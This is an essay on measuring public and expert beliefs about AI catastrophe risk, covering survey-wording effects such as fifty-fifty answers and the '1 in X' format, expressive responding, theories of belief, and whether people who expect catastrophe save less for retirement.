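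## How much of the stated probability comes from the wording of the question?

When people think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, the wording of the question can almost entirely determine the probability they give. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When the institute asked the same people again in a different format, their median was 1 in 30 million. Answers of 50% are also unreliable, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In both cases, someone may give an alarming number and do nothing about AI without acting against their beliefs.

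### When 50% means "I don't know"

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of 50%. In two studies reported in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that this "blip" appeared when people had to supply their own number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the options written out. People who believed the chance was even would have picked 50% from the scale too, so Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people were using the number to say they did not know. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2000) traced the habit to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty chance", which people can use without meaning 50%.

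Printing the whole scale is therefore the best-supported remedy. Pollsters can also explain the scale first or ask people afterwards what they meant. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told respondents that 50% means an event is "equally likely as unlikely". *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A pollster could put the same follow-up to everyone who answers 50% about AI.

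*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed a statistical correction for data already collected, which redistributes the excess 50s among the other answers. Deleting every 50 would remove too many, because some people do mean an even chance, and the economics paper *What can we learn from the fifties?* describes only some of these answers as "probably uninformative". Even when there is no spike at 50, some people may not have had an estimate. In *Touching beliefs*, people answered health questions using either beans or a slider on a touchscreen. The researchers pointed out that someone aiming for 50% on the slider might stop at 49% by mistake, so they allowed a margin of 2.5 points.

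A small number of fifty-fifty answers can raise an average considerably. Suppose 60% of a sample answer 1%, 20% answer 10%, and the remaining 20% answer 50% because they don't know. The mean is 0.6 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.6%. Without the 50% answers it would be 3.25%, so the people who had no estimate nearly quadrupled it. The median is 1% either way, but only because most of the sample answered 1%. If 40% had answered 50%, with the others divided between 1% and 10% in the same proportions as before, the median would have been 10%.

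Real answers are more spread out than this. When the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, as in the example, but the median was about 15%. Fifty-fifty answers may well have raised that median, though they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between 1% and 15%. They all lie above the median, so if they made up 20% of the sample, removing them would lower the median to the original 40th percentile. If 30% of the sample answered 1% or less, fifty-fifty answers would have to make up 40% of the sample before removing them lowered the median to 1%.

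The same arithmetic applies to AI researchers, whose mean answer to the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%. If one in ten of them answered fifty-fifty, removing those answers would lower the mean to 12.4% and leave the median at 5% or slightly lower. The true share of such answers is unknown, but their larger effect on the mean is a good reason to trust the median more. Fifty-fifty answers can also make people look easier to persuade than they are. Some of the Harvard audience who began at 50% may have been forming a first opinion rather than revising an old one.

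Pollsters can avoid the number 50 by offering answers in words, but the choice of words can also affect the results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause extinction, and the most common answer was "not at all likely." It estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which set no time limit, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Some of those people were presumably thinking of the distant future, but the different answer options may also have raised the figure.

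### Why small probabilities come out too large

Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 can't report that belief if they have to answer with a whole percentage. The closest options are 0%, which would mean that it can't happen, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. If half of the people with this belief chose each answer, their mean would be 0.5%, fifty times what they believe. Allowing decimals solves this only for people who are comfortable with a number like 0.01%.

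Mistakes add to the problem because nobody can answer below zero, so errors in very low estimates mostly raise the average. Suppose 95% of a sample answer 0.01% and mean it, while the other 5% aren't paying attention and answer at random, averaging 50%. The sample's mean is then about 2.5%, almost all of it from the random answers.

People who mean to give a low probability may still choose one that others would find frightening. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, recalled a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger paraphrased her answer, Khan said she had to be an optimist and so would lean toward a lower risk, and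 suggested about 15%.

David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis offer a general account of such errors in *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (2018). They were studying why people overestimate the size of small groups in the population and underestimate the size of large ones. On their account, people who are unsure of a proportion hedge by moving their answer toward a default value, and they do so on a scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The model is a weighted average:

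log-odds(reported) = *w* × log-odds(true) + (1 − *w*) × log-odds(default)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when people are less sure. If the default is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the last term disappears. With equal weights (*w* = ½), the reported odds are then the square root of the true odds. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999, whose square root is about 1 to 100, so the person reports about 1%.

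For AI catastrophe nobody knows the true probability, so "true" has to stand for what a person would answer without hedging. The results depend heavily on the default:

| Belief before hedging | Reported if the default is 50% | Reported if the default is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1% | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
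| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |

Running the model backwards with equal weights and a default of 50% would turn the researchers' medians of 5% and 10% into about 1 in 360 and 1 in 80. The equal weights are only an illustration, and someone who has thought hard about AI might hedge very little. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes corrections based on log-odds as a widely used remedy for distorted forecasts. But forecasters normally choose the size of the correction by checking past predictions against what happened, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check against.

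A pull toward 50% also can't explain every mismatch between the public and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, but the general public said 35%. Hedging can move an answer closer to 50% but not past it. The public apparently does find this event less likely than experts do, so people aren't simply giving high numbers to anything bad that involves AI.

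### Asking for "1 in X"

The institute's format experiment grew out of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made and debated forecasts about threats to humanity from June to October 2022. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited online through Prolific, about the same risks.

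The graduates first answered in percentages. The institute later showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each risk.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, in percentages | Public, as "1 in X" |
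|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The public's estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 for AI and 750,000 for all causes. Before the change, the graduates' estimates had looked like a sensible compromise between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's explanation, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, is that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that the examples gave them something to compare with.

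The institute introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, however, and the format may have lowered the answers even without the examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who wants to convey that a danger is remote may therefore need a much smaller number in the "1 in X" format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group more common events as "1 in X", such as 1 in 6 for a die roll.

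The examples certainly affected some people's answers for reasons that had little to do with a better sense of scale. When the institute repeated the exercise without its lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger acknowledges that they may have badly misjudged the probability, but they may instead have meant that the risk was very low. If so, 2% and 1 in 30 million are both ways of saying "practically never" rather than measures of what they believe.

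In the table, the median estimate for extinction from any cause is 2.5 times the estimate for extinction from AI in percentages, but twice the AI estimate in the "1 in X" format. If percentages had merely squeezed a wide range of beliefs into a narrow one, a format without that problem should have spread the answers out and increased this ratio. These are only two pairs of rounded medians, but they fit the idea that the new format has its own, far lower default better than the idea that it removes the pull of any default.

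Examples can also push answers up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer Karger gave of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

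The best way to find out which format is more accurate is to test them on questions like that one, where the answer is known. By September 2024 the institute had begun a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce better forecasts of rare events, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. The experiment would rule out formats that fail on known risks such as lightning and bee stings, but a format that succeeds on those may still fail on extinction, which has no record of past cases to learn from.

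The medians also don't show what happened to the highest answers. If 5% of the graduates had still said 1 in 2 in the new format, the mean would have been at least 2.5%, even with a median of 1 in 30 million. Someone who answers 2% but means "practically never" isn't failing to act on a fear. That doesn't apply to someone who tells The Argument that extinction is likely, and the experiment gives no particular reason to think that a list of rare events would change their answer.

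### Do researchers have the same problem?

The institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters by the time of the interview, so the evidence about them is indirect. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. For example, if the format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

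Tournament forecasters were at least willing to give probabilities below 1%. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Some AI experts go much lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

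People can state small probabilities more easily than they can estimate them accurately. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes looked between 10% and 90% likely, which gave them little practice with rare events. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* discusses the institute's own doubt about whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. It suggests, among other things, having people choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. It also argues plausibly that errors at this level are mostly overestimates, since hardly anyone ever thinks about events as rare as 1 in 100 million.

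Asking experts about many dangers one at a time may inflate the total further, because small overestimates on each question add up. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They thought that if organizations carried on as they were, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. They surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower. But the institute's 2026 panel gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event that could qualify with only 50 deaths. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups differed and *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which announced the study of 24 risks, charted means rather than medians.

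Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were neither superforecasters nor specialists in catastrophe, so they probably fall somewhere between the tournament's participants and the public. Their median was 5% with or without a 100-year limit, which suggests that 5% is partly a conventional way to say "unlikely but worth worrying about". We don't know how much the wording affected their answers, so it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a precise estimate or to assume that different wording would lower it to 1 in 30 million.

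### Which comparisons can we still trust?

When one person gives several estimates in the same format, comparisons between them are more reliable than the estimates themselves. The graduates put the risk from AI at 40% of the total risk of extinction when they answered in percentages, and at half of it in the "1 in X" format. That share changed little, even though the estimates themselves fell by a factor of more than half a million.

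Experts' answers also change with the details of the question, which they would not do if they were a fixed verbal habit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates may all be too high, but the experts clearly think faster progress is more dangerous.

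Estimates from different people are harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. They may see the world as more fragile or just use bigger numbers. Some of the high estimates could also reflect a poor grasp of the question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares participants by how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But people with unusually high estimates might do badly at this task because they assume others think as they do. So a researcher who says 10% is probably more worried than one who says 1%, though not necessarily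 ten times as worried.

The public's ranking of extinction threats stays fairly similar across question formats. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, against 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. In 2023, YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI, still far fewer than picked any of those three. Seeing AI on the list may have reminded people of it or, as Rethink Priorities suggests, reassured them that it wasn't a silly answer. In the US poll of April 2023, which allowed only one choice, Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% of adults thought AI the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

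## Do people believe what they tell the pollster?

Most people are probably not lying when they tell a pollster that AI could end humanity. When researchers pay survey respondents for correct answers about political facts, or otherwise press them to be accurate, the differences between Republicans' and Democrats' answers shrink by only about a quarter on average. But people can honestly give an answer they thought up a moment earlier, or one they accept but never use. Whether such an answer counts as a belief depends partly on what a belief is, and political scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about that.

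### Opinions formed during the interview

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same political questions. One was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and many people switched sides from one interview to the next. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that a minority held firm views on this question and the others answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

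By Converse's standard, someone who really believes that AI may end humanity would at least give the same answer a year later, unless something had changed her mind. Suppose 20% of the voters polled by The Argument had no view and in effect tossed a coin. They would make up 10 points of the 27% who called extinction likely, and if the magazine polled everyone again, about 10% of the whole sample would switch answers by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned the same college graduates twice, but it changed the format in between, so the lower answers the second time don't show how many people would have changed their answers without the new format.

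However, Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with steady views look unstable. "Likely" is vague, so a voter who puts the chance of extinction at about 50% might reasonably say in June that it is likely and in September that it isn't.

John Zaller offered a more charitable explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people hold many conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A voter may have heard a famous scientist warn about extinction and also have used a chatbot to plan a holiday. After several poll questions about the dangers of AI, she remembers the warning, but in the voting booth she thinks about her rent. On this view, she would really believe in the danger only if most of what occurred to her about AI, in most settings, pointed toward catastrophe. If Zaller is right, the gap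 between concern and priority is fairly unsurprising, because a poll about AI and an election bring different thoughts to mind.

### What would count as really believing it?

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber allows for beliefs that are sincere and stable but rarely affect what people do. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), he writes that intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a step ahead, come from perception and automatic inference, and that people use them without noticing. People hold a reflective belief because another belief supports it, such as "scientists say so", and they may only half understand it.

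Hugo Mercier illustrates the difference in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) with a 2016 rumor that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. Many Americans told pollsters they believed it. Some left the restaurant bad reviews, but almost none did anything more. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Mercier argues that this man, unlike the others, acted as one would expect of someone who took the rumor literally.

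Someone with an intuitive belief in AI catastrophe would draw conclusions from it without being prompted. News of a more capable model would worry her before any pollster called, and a 30-year mortgage might seem odd to her. Hardly anyone could have formed the belief intuitively, though, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and most people have only experts' word for the danger. Relying on experts doesn't by itself explain their inaction, since people also learn about germs from experts and still wash their hands.

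In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that people rely on a factual belief in every setting and give it up when the evidence turns against it. Religious credence guides them mainly in settings such as worship, resists contrary evidence, and helps to mark who belongs to the group. He was writing about religion, but the distinction can also apply to a person who discusses extinction with like-minded friends and otherwise plans her life as usual. If she held the danger as a factual belief, she would consider it when making financial decisions and voting, and would revise her estimate if AI systems proved safer or less safe than she expected. The Harvard newcomers who raised their estimates after a single talk were at least open to argument, although people can also adopt a credence on a speaker's authority.

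Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) supports a more charitable view of the inactive voter, who may believe what she tells the pollster. Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, considers visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon who believe that it will hold them but tremble anyway. She calls this automatic reaction, a bundle of associations, feelings and urges, an "alief". With AI the mismatch would be reversed. A voter may believe that advanced AI is dangerous but feel no fear in her daily experience of a polite chatbot that corrects her spelling. On this account, she really believes it if she accepts it on the evidence, even though she lacks the gut reaction. Her failure to vote on AI would then be weak evidence about what she believes.

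Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, rejects the assumption that a person must either believe something or not. His paper *In-Between Believing* (2001) treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to say a thing, be surprised if it proves false, draw conclusions from it and act on it. Someone with only some of these dispositions is somewhere between believing and not believing. A voter who sincerely calls extinction likely and agrees with each new warning, but has never let the thought affect a decision, has perhaps half of what full belief would require. If many voters are like her, no survey can establish how many people "really" believe that AI may end humanity, because the number depends on how many of the dispositions are required to count as belief.

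Schwitzgebel's account seems the best fit for people who say one thing consistently and do another. The other accounts are still useful because they point to different evidence: repeated interviews for Converse, behavior across settings for Van Leeuwen, and physical signs of fear for Gendler. All of them also have to allow for the word "may". A person who gives catastrophe a 5% chance has no reason to behave like the man with the rifle, and she does not contradict herself by continuing to pay her mortgage.

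### Cheering for a side

People may also give pollsters answers they don't believe, which is called expressive responding. The clearest demonstration came just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his press secretary claimed that the crowd had been the largest ever. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults using photographs of that crowd and of the larger one at an inauguration of Barack Obama. They asked half of the sample which photo came from which event, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Those Trump voters could have been honestly mistaken.

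The other half only had to say which photo showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the visibly emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted. Carelessness might account for 2 or 3 of the 15 points. The other 12 or so are hard to explain unless those people saw the right answer and gave the wrong one to support their side. Ross and Levy repeated the study some years later in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*. The result held up but was smaller, according to *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

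Few survey questions can be settled with a photograph, so researchers usually test whether people believe their answers by offering money for correct ones. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. They surveyed 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both while George W. Bush was president, and offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They then counted how often each party's supporters erred in their own side's favor and how often they erred against it.

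Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were flattering mistakes and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. In the 2008 survey, some people instead saw a message explaining that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking them to be as accurate as they could. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for people offered money and 9.9 for people who got neither. These estimates are rough (the 5.4-point effect of payment has a standard error of 2.6), but they suggest that asking people to be accurate works about as well as paying them.

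The treatments made no difference to people who knew little about politics, but they reduced bias among the better informed, who presumably knew a more accurate answer and needed a reason to give it. This matters for AI because a voter who has no idea how likely extinction is can't give a more accurate answer, however much a pollster offers. John Bullock and colleagues addressed this problem in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by also paying people a smaller amount to admit they did not know. Paying only for correct answers reduced the differences between the parties by more than half, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced them by about 80%. Many of the partisan answers had evidently come from people who were guessing.

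Later work suggests these early results were unusually large. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarizes Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies, which tested 242 questions in total. Treatments meant to discourage expressive responding reduced partisan bias by about 25% on average, and the correlation between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers rose only from 0.81 to 0.86. Such treatments hardly change how many people endorse some well-known rumors. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways of getting Republicans to drop the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that few of those who endorsed it were being insincere.

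The remaining bias does not necessarily reflect considered beliefs. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, attributes some of it to "congenial inference", in which people who don't know a fact guess in their party's favor. They guess sincerely, but may never have thought about the matter.

Party loyalty can explain very little of what Americans say about AI and extinction. In the Public First poll, 63% of respondents said the risk was at least moderate, and Harris and Trump voters differed by only 10 points. If expressive responding accounted for a quarter of that gap, the average Graham found, it would explain 2.5 points. The same fraction of the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's poll is about 4 points.

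People can also use their answers to express feelings other than party loyalty. Someone who resents technology companies may call extinction likely to complain about them. If Democrats and Republicans share that resentment, it would raise both parties' answers without opening a gap between them, so experiments on partisan bias could not detect it. A survey could look for this effect by first giving people a chance to say what they think of the companies, then checking whether fewer of them call extinction likely.

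Even when people mean what they say, they may not act on it. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people for economic predictions and found no sign of expressive responding. This suggests that Republicans and Democrats sincerely expected different things after the 2024 election. Yet Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports research on five earlier presidential elections in which the winners' supporters became more optimistic about the economy but did not change their spending. They may have just been showing support for their party. They may also have expected the country to prosper without expecting a raise themselves, just as a voter can expect AI to transform the world without connecting this to her own life.

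Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that when people are paid for correct answers, the views they report may not be the ones that guide their behavior. A Republican might give the true unemployment rate to earn $2 and still vote on his usual picture of the economy. So if payment lowered the share of voters who call extinction likely, the concern of those who changed their answers could still affect how they act.

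### Money before doomsday

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that Judgment Day would come on May 21, 2011. His followers expected to be taken up to heaven then, after which money would be no use to them. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) used the prophecy to run what they believe was the first experiment to attach financial stakes to a religious belief.

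Shortly before the date Camping had set for Christ's return, researchers offered some of his followers repeated choices between $5 right away and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. They offered the same choices to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but set no date for it. The two groups together had only a few dozen people. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the immediate $5, even to $500 later, while the Adventists were mostly willing to wait for a modestly larger sum.

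The size of the offers makes this a demanding test. Let *q* be the chance, in a participant's own estimation, that the later payment will arrive and be of use. Ignoring ordinary impatience, she should take $5 over $500 only if

5 > 500 × *q*, which means *q* < 1%.

A follower who was 90% sure of the prophecy would have valued the later payment at $50 and should have waited. Only people who were more than 99% sure, or who acted as if they were, had reason to refuse. Followers might also have refused because they distrusted the researchers or badly needed cash, but then many of the Adventists should have refused too.

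Some followers may have had private doubts. Augenblick and his colleagues model faith as something people demand, following the logic of Pascal's wager, in which a person weighs the spiritual rewards of believing against what she must give up for it. Someone who expects an eternal reward for faith and punishment for doubt would be foolish to give up her faith for $500. Her choice would then reveal how much she valued believing as well as how probable she thought the prophecy was. Either way, these people did more than state a belief to a stranger. They also let it govern a decision about money, which is what Van Leeuwen would ask of a factual belief, though it governed only one small decision about the prophecy itself.

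### Could the same test work for AI?

The followers' choices about money showed their belief so clearly because they were certain of the prophecy and its date was close. Most people who worry about AI name no date and are far from certain. The table shows how much extra money a person with each belief could justify asking for in return for waiting, if they assume the danger is spread evenly over time and have no other reason to prefer money now.

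| Belief about AI catastrophe | Extra needed to wait four weeks for $100 | Extra needed to wait ten years for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance by 2100 | Half a cent | $0.70 |
| 60% chance by 2100 | 9 cents | $13 |
| 50% chance within ten years | 53 cents | $100 |

At an interest rate of 4%, anyone would want an extra $48 after ten years, whatever they thought of AI. People also differ widely in their patience and in how much they trust a researcher to pay them in 2036. An experiment could not detect the 70 cents amid this variation, and would need a very large sample to detect even the $13. The method could detect only the beliefs of people who expect catastrophe soon. The same problem generally affects attempts to infer beliefs about AI from how people save and bet.

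Paying for correct answers, as Prior and colleagues did, fails for another reason. Nobody can collect a prize for having predicted human extinction. Only people who said humanity would survive could ever win, so the prize gives everyone a reason to say so, whatever they believe. Survival also wouldn't prove that someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% was wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament avoided waiting for the outcome by scoring participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts, but that rewards knowing what others will say.

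No one appears to have published an equivalent of the doomsday experiment for AI, but pollsters could approximate it usefully with existing methods. They could ask 3,000 voters The Argument's question and show a random half of them the appeal for accuracy and a clearly marked "don't know" option. Unlike a prize, an appeal can be used when nobody knows the right answer. With 1,500 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, so a fall from 27% to, say, 20% would be good evidence that some of the original answers were careless or expressive. Reinterviewing everyone three months later would show how many of the rest had a stable opinion.

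They could then pay the same voters for accurate predictions about the next year, as in the experiment on economic expectations, such as whether an AI system will cause an accident that kills at least 50 people. If those who call extinction likely also give higher probabilities for such events, and keep to them when money is at stake, their fear is connected to their other expectations. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because a person can consistently expect AI to seem safe until a sudden catastrophe. The researchers could also offer voters who expect catastrophe within a decade a choice between money now and more money in ten years, and compare their choices with those of equally patient people who don't expect one.

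## Would someone who expected catastrophe save less or bet against the market?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years at 5% or 10% has almost no reason to save less, but someone who puts it at 50% does, and a few such people have stopped saving for retirement. Betting against the stock market is a weaker test of belief, because many people who fear AI also expect it to make companies very profitable before anything goes wrong.

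Skeptics nevertheless often tell worried people that they don't act like they believe it. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Someone who really believed that AI might soon end humanity would save less, or would bet on the disaster.
2. The people who say they believe it do neither.
3. Therefore they don't really believe it.

Some skeptics instead conclude from the same behavior that the danger is small. The behavior alone doesn't show this, because people who don't act on their warnings may just be lazy, and even an insincere warning can be right by accident. A doctor's smoking isn't evidence that smoking is safe. The skeptics also have to assume that people with money at stake tend to find out the truth, so that if the danger were large, somebody would trade on it and prices would reflect it. Their claim that the danger is small therefore has to rest mainly on market prices, while the charge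 of insincerity has to rest on what particular people do with their money.

### How much less should they save?

The answer depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the danger is the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years implies a hazard rate of

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

A 10% chance over 20 years comes to about 0.5% a year, and a 50% chance to about 3.5%.

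Economists have a standard formula for the interest rate, after inflation, at which a person is content to save neither more nor less than she does:

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is her time preference, or how strongly she prefers having things sooner, and *g* is the rate at which she expects her spending to grow. Her risk aversion is *σ*, which in this formula also measures how much she dislikes uneven spending over time. The formula adds the hazard rate because savings are useless to someone who doesn't live to spend them. If the market pays less than *r*, she should save less or borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who study how AI could affect interest rates, set *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and normal growth at 1.8%, which makes *r* 2.8% when there is no danger.

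A simple model turns this into an amount of saving. Suppose she divides her income between spending now and spending in retirement 20 years away, and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends (the case where *σ* is 1). If she saves a share *s* and has a probability *q* of living to use it, she should choose *s* to maximize

ln(1 − *s*) + *wq* ln(*s*), which gives *s* = *wq* / (1 + *wq*).

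The weight *w* measures how much retirement matters to her. If *w* is 0.176, she would save 15% of her income if there were no danger.

| Chance of catastrophe | Hazard rate per year | Interest rate she needs | Share of income she saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| 5% within 20 years | 0.3% | 3.1% | 14.4% |
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5% | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 25% by 2100 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
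| 50% by 2100 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| 50% within 20 years | 3.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.2% |

Someone earning $60,000 who went from expecting no danger to expecting a 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years would save about $780 less a year. Rent, children and pay raises change people's saving by far more than that. Expecting a 50% chance over the same period would cut saving by nearly half. With a risk aversion of 2, saving falls less, to 14.3% of income at a 10% chance and 11.1% at a 50% chance.

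The expected date of a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% by 2100. If they think the risk is spread evenly over the century, they should save nearly as much as anyone else, but many of them probably think it is concentrated in the next decade or two. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely gave no date. A voter who meant a 50% chance by 2100 should save 12.8% of her income instead of 15%. So the argument's first premise, as applied to saving, is false for almost everyone in the surveys.

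### People who have stopped saving

The premise is more reasonable for people at the bottom of the table, and some of them behave as it predicts. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still has the 401(k), a tax-favored retirement account, that he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about ten years (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. Under the model, a person with that belief and 20 years until retirement would save about 4% of income. Soares contributes slightly less than that, although he already had some savings.

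Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the journalist Rob Price that he has less money each year. Price's article for *Business Insider*, which the Chinese site 虎嗅网 republished in translation in October 2026, also describes an AI researcher who goes by Henry and sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry planned a home shelter against engineered germs, with three years of food, for under $10,000. A shelter is one of the few purchases that would be worth more during a catastrophe, if people could survive it indoors.

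Someone can expect catastrophe and still reject violence, although a harsher version of the argument is that a true believer would turn to it. Violence is wrong, and it would not work, because it would discredit the cause while other developers carried on. Soares himself says he wants to lobby governments for treaties.

However, a lack of retirement savings doesn't show that someone expects catastrophe. Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save, a claim Schrager (2026) disputes in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. Someone who believed Musk could save as little as someone who believed Soares.

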